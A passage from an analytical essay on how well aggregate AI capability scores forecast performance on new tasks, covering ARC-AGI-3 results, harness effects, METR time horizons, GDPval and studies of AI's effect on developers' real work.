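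GPT-5's mean error was 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 for results from 2025. Always forecasting the average score would have produced errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points, so GPT-5's error was about a third lower, without access to the questions. Seven doctoral students who made 20 forecasts each had a mean error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always forecasting the average on the same results.

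GPT-5 might have memorized the results from its training data, so Park and colleagues took precautions. They checked 60 descriptions by hand; one still identified its benchmark, but none revealed a score. The 2025 results come from papers published after GPT-5's training data ends. When GPT-5 could search the web freely, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, so the researchers built a search tool that excluded those papers and used it for the main search tests.

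The most convincing check used 79 results from newly released papers that search engines had not yet indexed. GPT-5's mean error on these was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for the average, so memorized results can't explain most of its success. Park and colleagues don't rule out indirect leaks, such as earlier discussion of a similar benchmark.

The descriptions came from finished papers, which give details that a plan may not have settled yet, so the task was probably easier than a real forecast. All the forecasts were for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the errors could be larger for newer models. Among the 2025 results, brand-new datasets were only slightly harder to forecast (an error of 15.1 points) than established ones (14.7 points).

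Park and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could predict which of two tasks a model would do better on. They paired parts of the same benchmark and checked whether the part with the higher predicted score also had the higher real score for the same model. GPT-5 did much better than guessing, especially when the real scores were far apart. GPT-5 can therefore help to tell a hard task from an easy one, but this result is not evidence that it can tell which of two models will do better.

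The researchers classified the causes of GPT-5's 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy scores. In 32%, GPT-5 underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps. In 22%, it assumed that a model's general capabilities would carry over equally well to different tasks, which is also the risk of relying on an aggregate score.

A broker who described the customs task to GPT-5 and got a forecast of 75% should expect the real score to differ from the forecast by about 15 points on average. A forecast with that much error might be enough to rule out a hopeless task, but it couldn't show whether a model gets nine in ten declarations right.

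### The first scores on ARC-AGI-3

A model might also lack an ability that no rubric or description mentions, and an aggregate score could miss it too. The ADeLe Team explains that factor analysis can't detect an ability that nearly all models lack, because it causes no differences between them. The team's own rubrics leave out navigation and cover only written tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 tests an ability that earlier benchmarks may have missed. It consists of short games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player must discover what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win.

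*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the benchmark's designers kept its games new. They avoided similarities with existing video games and compared the new games with each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. This doesn't show that a typical person could finish all the games.

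The score for each level depends on how efficiently the player finishes it:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among testers who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human figure.

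The games appeared in March 2026, when aggregate scores were at record highs. The leading models scored almost nothing:

| Model | Score at launch |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |

These scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private. In a game with five levels, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the score. Opus 4.6 could have reached 0.50% by finishing the first level of four games as efficiently as a person, or of all 55 games with nearly four times as many actions as a person. Either way, it made almost no progress beyond the opening levels, which the designers made easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds.

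### Whether aggregate scores foretold the result

Aggregate scores did not predict how low these results would be. An analyst in March had no estimate of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty or slope and might have used those of the original ARC-AGI, the static puzzles from the same series. That would have given a forecast of 72% for a model with an ECI of 150, which GPT-5 had reached in August 2025.

The scoring rule explains only part of this miss. A model that finished 72% of every game's levels, by weight, but used twice as many actions as a person would score 18%, still 36 times the best score at launch. A careful analyst might have refused to use figures from puzzles with such a different format, but would then have had no forecast of how high scores would be.

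The launch scores are much weaker evidence of whether aggregate scores can predict the order of models. Four models give only six pairs, and a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the real one exactly. The gap between first and second place was also smaller than the gain from finishing one opening level, in just one of the 55 games, at human efficiency. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% in the March version of the paper, and Opus 4.6 took first place only in the April revision.

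Later models scored far higher. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, obtained with different harnesses.

The last column below shows how many actions a model would have needed, compared with a person, if it had finished every level with the same efficiency. These figures are valid only if the scoring rule has not changed since April.

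| Model and conditions | Score | Actions, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | 14 times as many, far over the limit |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% | 1.8 times as many |
| GPT-6 Astra, September, standard harness | 62.7% | 1.3 times as many |
| GPT-6 Astra, September, provider's adapter | 99.9% | About the same |

These three models rank in order of release, so their scores can't show whether an aggregate score predicts anything that release dates don't. To find out, researchers would need to record forecasts for a dozen or more models of similar age before a new test opens, then compare the forecasts with the results once some scores are well above zero.

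Squaring makes the later rise look steeper. GPT-6 Astra scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5 on the standard harness, but if both finished every level, it used only about 30% fewer actions. Squaring can't explain the rise from March to July, though. A model that finished every level within the limit would already have scored about 4%, so models must have begun to finish many more levels.

### Different harnesses, different scores

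GPT-6 Astra's two September scores, one with the standard harness and one with an adapter, were published on the same day and are 37 points apart. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare all developers' models under the same conditions. The adapter uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context during a game. If GPT-6 Astra finished every level under both harnesses, it used about a fifth fewer actions with the adapter. The same reduction would have raised a low score by much less.

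For individual games, a harness can make an even bigger difference. At launch, the foundation tested models with only a short prompt telling them they were playing a game and should try to win. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on all 25. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

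The first of these results shows that the model could read the grid and send valid moves, so the format alone didn't cause its failures. The model lacked a suitable strategy, which the harness supplied. The second result shows that a strategy built for some games may be useless in others. The foundation left harnesses out of its official launch scores because people who know the games can put their own solutions into the software.

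This makes sense for measuring how a model performs without help, but a buyer can use whatever software works. A forecast of a model's level of performance should specify the harness, and an aggregate score can't, since it assigns the model the same ability with every harness. A harness can also change how models rank if it helps some more than others.

### Tests designed to be hard

The launch scores may have been low by design. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A near-zero score on a test chosen because models fail it doesn't show how often aggregate scores would mislead on an ordinary new task. The results from Park and colleagues are a better guide to that, and their typical error of about 15 points is much smaller than the error on ARC-AGI-3.

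The objection is weaker as a defence of aggregate scores. Hundreds of people could play the games without training, while the top-ranked models could hardly start them. High aggregate scores therefore don't guarantee even modest success on every task that people can manage. The rules for choosing individual games were also based on people and random play, which had to solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. Those rules don't single out one company's model for failure, as keeping only the questions that model got wrong would.

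### Two explanations for the rapid rise

The best score rose from 0.5% to 30% in about four months, much faster than on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed below 20% for about five years, until 2024.

One explanation for the recent rise is that models became better in general at exploring, remembering what they had tried and planning ahead. Earlier progress on ARC-AGI-1 gives this some support. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the breakthrough on that test to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, and says the same advance made AI coding tools useful. If the recent rise has a similar cause, other unfamiliar tasks should have become easier too.

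The other explanation is that developers prepared models for the test itself, for example by training them on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes that training on similar tasks helped models with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, which wasn't in the prompt. This suggests that its training data contained many ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

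By design, ARC-AGI-3 limits what a developer can gain by studying its public games. There are only 25 of them, and the private games are harder and rely on largely different rules. Practice on a wide variety of invented games could still help. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give the March and September models other games that come without instructions, made by designers with no connection to the series. If the newer models did far better on ARC-AGI-3 but only slightly better on those games, directed work would be the more likely explanation.

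General progress in AI should improve a model's work on customs declarations, even if nobody has trained it for them. Work aimed specifically at games would help much less, and a customs broker might have to wait for a developer to decide that customs forms were worth the same effort.

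## From test questions to agent tasks

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps and sees the results. Filling in a customs declaration is also an agent task if the model must search a shipping database, email the importer about a missing invoice and correct the form when the customs system rejects it. Many of the benchmarks behind aggregate scores require only a single answer. Anyone who uses these scores to forecast performance on agent tasks therefore assumes that skill at answering questions carries over to tasks with many steps.

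### How small errors build up

In the example of the 50-step declaration, a small gap in accuracy per step became a large gap on the whole task. If mistakes are again independent and uncorrected, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of 100-step tasks, and a model that gets 99.9% right finishes 90%. The first model can finish a 69-step task half the time, and the second can finish a 693-step task half the time, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy per step allows tasks ten times as long.

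Question benchmarks are bad at detecting that difference. On a test of 200 questions as easy as these steps, the two models would average 198 and 199.8 correct answers, and a few errors in the answer key could hide the gap. Analysts also tend to drop benchmarks on which top models score this high. An aggregate score may therefore contain little information about the reliability that long tasks need.

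The ability to recover from mistakes also helps on long tasks, and short questions test it only in part. A model answering a short question can correct itself while it reasons, but it gets no error message or rejected form when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced METR's time horizon, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use.

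Assuming that mistakes are independent can make a forecast too pessimistic, because real mistakes cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 80% of a set of 100-step tasks and gets 95% of steps right on the other 20%. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it finishes about 80% of the tasks, instead of the 37% it would finish if its mistakes were independent. Even a perfect measurement of average accuracy per step would therefore not be enough to forecast how many tasks a model finishes.

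### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provided early evidence that scores on test questions predict performance on agent tasks. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Ruan and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of computing power, which let them compare models from different developers, including models whose training details are secret.

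They applied the method to AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks, using data on 27 chat models. It has four steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on seven ordinary benchmarks, which cover knowledge, science questions, common sense, truthfulness, school mathematics and short programming problems.
2. Condense the scores into three principal components.
3. Fit the formula agent score = ceiling × σ(weighted sum of the components + constant), using only the weaker models. The ceiling can lie between 0.8 and 1.
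4. Apply the formula to the top tenth of models on each agent benchmark.

The top tenth was GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The forecasts were close to their real scores, although the models used for fitting had performed much worse.

Two models are very few for a test. GPT-4 also had the highest score on nearly all the ordinary benchmarks, so almost any method that links better question scores to better agent scores would have put it first. The result is better evidence of how well the method predicts scores than of how well it ranks models, but a close forecast for two models doesn't show how large the errors would usually be. Ruan and colleagues also chose three components partly because that number gave the best forecasts in most of their experiments, so the held-out scores had some influence on the method.

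The formula gave a large weight to HumanEval, the programming benchmark, for both collections. It also emphasised general knowledge for AgentBench and school mathematics for AgentBoard. These weights can change how models rank, because GPT-3.5 scored higher than Claude 2 on HumanEval (77% against 67%) but lower on MMLU, the knowledge benchmark (70% against 78.5%). Two or three components gave better forecasts for agent tasks than one or four. The study is thus better evidence for a weighted set of abilities than for a single aggregate score.

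Ruan and colleagues published forecasts for future models in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 new models. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, but the reported checks covered arithmetic, word puzzles and other questions, and included no agent tasks.

All of this is now dated, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and could handle only very short agent tasks. Zhu's later test used economic benchmarks, which included more recent agent tasks in banking and at the command line. A plain average forecast scores on these benchmarks almost as well as three factors did, though some of the other benchmarks were closely related to the ones being forecast.

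### Forecasts for January 2026

A harder test is to publish forecasts for agent tasks and wait for the results. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues did this for three benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted a straight line to leading models' general scores by release date, and an S-shaped curve relating general scores to benchmark scores. They then extended the line to January 2026 to predict a general score, and used the curve to convert it into a benchmark score.

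They tried two general scores, the first principal component of results on several benchmarks and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. To compare the methods, they repeatedly fitted each one to older models and used it to forecast newer models' scores on six question benchmarks. The table gives the root mean squared error for leading models.

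| Route to the forecast | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Release date, then first component | 8.2 |
| Release date, then user rating | 9.5 |
| Release date alone | 12.5 |
| Training compute, then first component | 10.5 |
| Training compute, then user rating | 19.7 |
| Training compute alone | 11.9 |

Adding a general score to forecasts based on release dates reduced their error by about a quarter to a third. However, the six benchmarks contained no agent tasks, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. The forecasts for January 2026 had a horizon of about ten months.

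Pimpale and colleagues based the agent forecasts on user ratings because nearly every leading model had one. These ratings come from votes instead of benchmark results, and they agreed only fairly well with aggregate capability scores (R² of 0.74), so the forecasts are indirect evidence about those scores.

The agent benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes Cybench as 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research engineering, and a score of 1 matches the expert baseline. The researchers ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and used METR's results for eight models on RE-Bench. They made separate forecasts for low elicitation, using their own simple harness, and high elicitation, using the best results from public leaderboards.

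| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 81% in December 2025, six points below the high-elicitation forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, respondents to a forecasting survey had predicted 88% for the end of the year, which was also too high. The 81% score doesn't test the low-elicitation forecast, which was for models in a much simpler harness.

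The same survey gives only an indirect comparison for the other two benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was basically right on RE-Bench but 20 points too low on Cybench. It attributes the Cybench error to some respondents not extending existing trends and overestimating developers' reluctance to publish high cybersecurity scores. Progress on the three benchmarks did not all run ahead of expectations or all fall behind, as it might have if all three closely followed one general ability.

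The six-point miss on SWE-bench Verified could come from the forecast, the benchmark's faulty tests or both. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, a model that solved every problem would score only about 84%. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed".

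The method also combines two forecasts, and their errors can offset each other. If user ratings rose faster than the straight line predicted, but agent scores rose more slowly with ratings than the curve predicted, the final figure could still be about right. To test the step from general scores to agent tasks on its own, researchers would have to put the actual ratings from January 2026 into the curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted in 2025.

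### The ECI and METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons allow a more direct comparison between an aggregate score and agent performance. METR gives the same software tasks to AI models and professional engineers, and uses the engineers' time as a measure of each task's length. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed, there are 228 tasks. About four people usually attempt each one, though experts' estimates replace measured times for 29% of the tasks. METR then fits a curve for each AI model:

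log-odds of success = constant − slope × log₂(human time)

The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the log-odds are zero. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes.

Ho and colleagues' line relating capability estimates to these horizons, which had an R² of 0.85 on held-out models, is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the line gives horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, or just over three and a half hours.

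The aggregate score did better than most single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its forecasts were worse than predicting the average horizon for every model, even though METR's tasks also involve software.

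These figures come from few models, because only about 26 had both a score from the ECI's method and a time horizon from METR, which leaves about ten for the test. If their horizons had a standard deviation of three doublings, or a factor of eight, an R² of 0.85 would leave a typical error of a factor of 2.2. A model with a forecast horizon of three hours could then easily have a real one between 80 minutes and nearly seven hours. That is accurate enough to distinguish models released years apart, but not most models released in the same month.

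One later forecast was off by about that much. According to Aigazine's *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon*, a secondary report, Epoch AI used the ECI to forecast a horizon of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's January 2026 table gives 5.3 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a fix that cut recent models' values by up to 20%, but a full 20% cut would still leave 4.3 hours. The forecast was too low, which fits Ho and colleagues' finding that their formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. If Claude models are better at coding than their aggregate scores suggest, forecasts of their horizons will tend to be too low.

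Forecasts for the newest models are hard to check because few test tasks are long enough. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses a version of the index that includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Its fit to known horizons has an R² above 0.99, but this measures agreement with the data used for fitting. The forecast for Claude Mythos Preview is 40.3 hours, while METR's longest task takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16. METR's own result for an early version of the model, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), was at least 16 hours, which is consistent with the forecast but also with a much shorter horizon.

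The same analysis forecasts a horizon of only 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview at 80% success, about a seventh of its 50% horizon. If every step had the same independent chance of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The larger drop suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so a model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. The customs broker wants nine in ten declarations to be right, and extending METR's curve through the 50% and 80% forecasts would give a 90% horizon of less than two hours.

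### What a time horizon measures

Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then again rises by a roughly constant amount per doubling. Their version forecast held-out results better. A model needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small error in an aggregate score can therefore cause a large error in the forecast horizon.

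Agreement between the two measures may also overstate how well each tracks ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that researchers choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. If so, the speed-up that both the ECI and METR's horizons showed in 2024 could come from a shared flaw in measurement. But the measures reward different things. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that a higher ECI requires progress on several benchmarks that are hard for other models, while a longer horizon requires more consistent success on longer coding tasks.

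A time horizon also depends on the kind of task. In early 2026, horizons estimated from WeirdML's machine-learning tasks were almost four times as long as METR's. METR has estimated horizons in other fields, but *BRIDGE* objects that these estimates rely on rules of thumb specific to each benchmark and on strong assumptions about how tasks are built. This objection is stronger for varied, open-ended work. A model with a three-hour horizon in software may have a much shorter or longer one in customs work, and the ECI can't show which.

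### One model in different harnesses

The harness affected results on ARC-AGI-3, even for GPT-6 Astra, and it affects results on ordinary agent benchmarks too. Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness gave models a command line, a way to run Python and a file editor. It stopped a run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). When a model ran out of room for text, the harness deleted the oldest messages, except the instructions. A capable model could therefore fail because the harness had deleted an early discovery or because it reached the message limit.

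With this harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public harness known to use a model of that name reached 62.2%. Such harnesses often give a model more computing time and separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, so differences between them could explain some of the gap. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the same gain would take almost 6 ECI points, more than the 5 that Epoch AI associated with a doubling of the time horizon.

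Pimpale and colleagues forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and around January 2028 with low elicitation, a gap of nearly two years. The gap was much smaller for Cybench, which they attribute to far fewer people having tried to improve results on it.

We can add a harness to the logistic formula as an extra term:

success = σ(slope × (ability + harness effect − difficulty))

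If a harness helps every model equally, success rates change but the models' ranking stays the same. Suppose instead that Model A has an ability of 1 and Model B has 0.5, on a task with a slope and a difficulty of 1. A new harness adds 0.5 for Model A and 1.5 for Model B, perhaps because its developers designed it around Model B.

| | Simple harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 62% |
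| Model B | 38% | 73% |

The aggregate scores would still put Model A ahead. Ho and colleagues also note that the outside results in their data generally don't use the same harness for every model, so some of what looks like a model's ability may come from better software built around it.

To compare models fairly, the broker could give each one the same tools, time limit and set of past declarations, and spend the same number of hours improving its prompts. If a supplier offers its own harness, the broker would need to test the model with that harness separately.

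## From benchmarks to paid work and research

A trial on past declarations would still be a test. The broker cares whether customs officers accept the declarations for live shipments and whether importers have to pay for corrections. These outcomes are external criteria because the people who need the work, rather than a benchmark's grader, judge its success for their own purposes. An aggregate capability score has predictive validity for customs work only if it forecasts such outcomes.

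Suppose the broker adopts a model with a high aggregate score but clears hardly any more shipments than before. The model may be unable to classify unusual goods, which no benchmark tested. Perhaps nobody told it that this customs office wants weights rounded up. It may draft declarations faster than the firm's only licensed reviewer can check them, or the staff may give it blurred scans and never ask it to try again. Only the missing ability counts against the score as a measure of what the model can do, since a skilled new employee would run into the other problems too. But any of them can make a forecast of shipments cleared too high.

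Some researchers give models realistic work and hire people to grade the results. Others measure what happens when people use AI in their own jobs. The second approach is closer to the real-world performance that capability scores are meant to forecast, but it makes the model's contribution harder to isolate.

### Freelance projects and professional tasks

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, most of them past jobs bought from freelancers in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

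In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Models have improved a good deal since then. Success rates this low can't reliably rank agents, so Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare agents' work in pairs. These comparisons can show which agent did better even when a client would reject both results, but the researchers tested too few agents to show how closely this ranking follows aggregate scores.

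*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark published at about the same time, made AI look far more capable. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, and experts rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's.

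Both benchmarks use realistic tasks and compare the AI's work with a professional's, but the best results were 45 percentage points apart, so a score forecast that was right for one would have been badly wrong for the other. The freelance projects were much longer, averaging 28.9 hours, and Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval concentrates on tasks many professions share, such as writing and web search.

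Neither benchmark covers the broker's whole job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with other people, and GDPval leaves out tasks that require such contact or proprietary software. GDPval's instructions contain all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less. A model that does well on GDPval might still fail to email the importer when an invoice is missing.

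Models' ranking on GDPval is easier to forecast than their absolute performance. Zhu forecast GDPval ratings fairly accurately from other benchmarks. After adjusting for release dates, Zhu also found that the ratings had a loading of 0.84 on a factor for agent tasks and realistic work, but only 0.13 on a factor for academic knowledge. An aggregate score based mainly on exam questions would therefore probably be a worse guide to GDPval than one that includes many agent tasks. Zhu's ratings come from comparisons between models' outputs, so they don't measure how much of the work a client would accept.

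The top of GDPval's original ranking did not match the ECI ranking. GPT-5's ECI is about 11 points higher than that of one configuration of Claude Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.1 did better on GDPval. GPT-5 was more accurate, but Opus 4.1 was better at layout and appearance, which few benchmarks reward. Part of the difference may come from the harness, because Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its own user interface to use its file-creation feature. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and inspect its layouts raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

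### Tests for particular occupations

A test written for one occupation might forecast results in that occupation better than an aggregate score does. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had language models write requests for 43 of GDPval's occupations and grade ten models' answers. They estimate that writing the requests cost less than $1,000, compared with over $500,000 for GDPval's tasks. Within each occupation, the models' scores on these tests and on GDPval had an average rank correlation of 0.67.

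Wan and colleagues claim in their introduction that their tests predict GDPval better than general benchmarks do. Their detailed results are weaker. The tests matched or beat general benchmarks in most comparisons, and only seven out of nine results were statistically significant. With ten models, a correlation of 0.67 in a single occupation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same ten models appear in all of them. Occupational tests may therefore predict GDPval better than general ones, but this study can't establish by how much.

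In related tests of individual work activities, models differed most at instructing and advising people, and least at checking things and maintaining records. Customs declarations mostly involve checking and keeping records, so even a correct ranking of models might make little difference to the broker, who could reasonably choose on price.

### Fixes that pass tests, and papers that fail review

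SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes automated tests, but in a real software project a maintainer must also agree to merge the fix into the shared code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these two standards. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to the code.) METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review fixes that five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 bugs. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged.

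The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how subjective such decisions can be. METR therefore adjusted the models' results:

adjusted rate = share of fixes the maintainers would merge ÷ 0.68

METR's figures imply that about 56% of the models' fixes passed the automated tests, while the maintainers would have merged about 21%. After the adjustment, the merge rate rises to just over 30%, and METR puts the average gap at 24 percentage points. The benchmark score was therefore much higher than the share of bugs the models could fix to a project's satisfaction.

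Only part of that gap reflects limits in the models' abilities. Maintainers rejected some fixes because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem, which the tests were too weak to catch. They rejected others that worked but didn't follow the project's standards, and METR thinks better prompts could prevent many of those rejections. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a fix after a maintainer comments on it.

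The maintainers' decisions also reveal differences between models that the tests miss. Although Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 bugs, METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Opus 4's 60 passing fixes were also an increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 51, but maintainers would merge about the same number from each model. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. But when scores are close, the better choice may depend on a quality that the benchmark doesn't measure.

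Research has even fewer automatic checks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from the data a model was built on. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on each question, with $3,000 for its own use, rented processors for experiments and web access. The original authors then reviewed Claude's papers as they would conference submissions.

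The agent did all the engineering. It repaired faults in its rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. People stepped in to work around a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had both found the agent's initial ideas reasonable, but the agent tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and wrote up negative results. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections during the work, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

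A forecast based on engineering benchmarks could have been right about the experiments but wrong about the papers. Kirgis and colleagues had also asked collaborators for forecasts. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agent to get stuck on engineering errors, but it didn't. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

The most likely reason for the rejections is that the agent lacked judgement about which experiments were worth running and when to start again. It had money left, and it spent less time exploring ideas than instructed. The harness is a less likely cause, because many of the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so the rejections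 don't show that a person would have done better in six days. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study covered only two questions and two models, so it can't show whether models with higher aggregate scores write better papers.

### What happened when developers used AI

Randomised trials can measure the effect of AI on people's real work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at three companies. The companies gave some of their 4,867 developers an early assistant that suggested code completions. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

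By contrast, in a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers were slower when they used AI, even though their tools were more advanced. Other economists describe the effect as a 19% loss of productivity. The slowdown surprised METR partly because the best models at the time could fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified without help.

Nobody could have forecast this reversal from the models' scores alone, because the trial where developers slowed down used the better models. But the two groups of developers differed, and less experienced developers gained more in the company trials. An expert who knows a project well has less to gain from a suggestion and may spend longer correcting it. So the slowdown is weak evidence about what the models could do, but a good reason not to convert a benchmark score directly into hours saved. Both trials also used tools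 that are now old.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied newer tools using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The latest tools, including agents that work without supervision, came with a 180% increase in commits (saved sets of changes to code). The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. More new apps appeared in app marketplaces, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

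Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and prepare releases. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work, and neither is a good substitute for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, and their estimate of how poorly one replaces the other, the formula is

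output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1 and code rises to 2.8, output rises only to 1.24. Unless human work also increases, output can't exceed 1.26, however much code the AI writes. A more capable model could therefore get a much higher aggregate score and barely change the number of releases. If review is the bottleneck, the small rise in releases doesn't mean the score overstated the model's coding ability.

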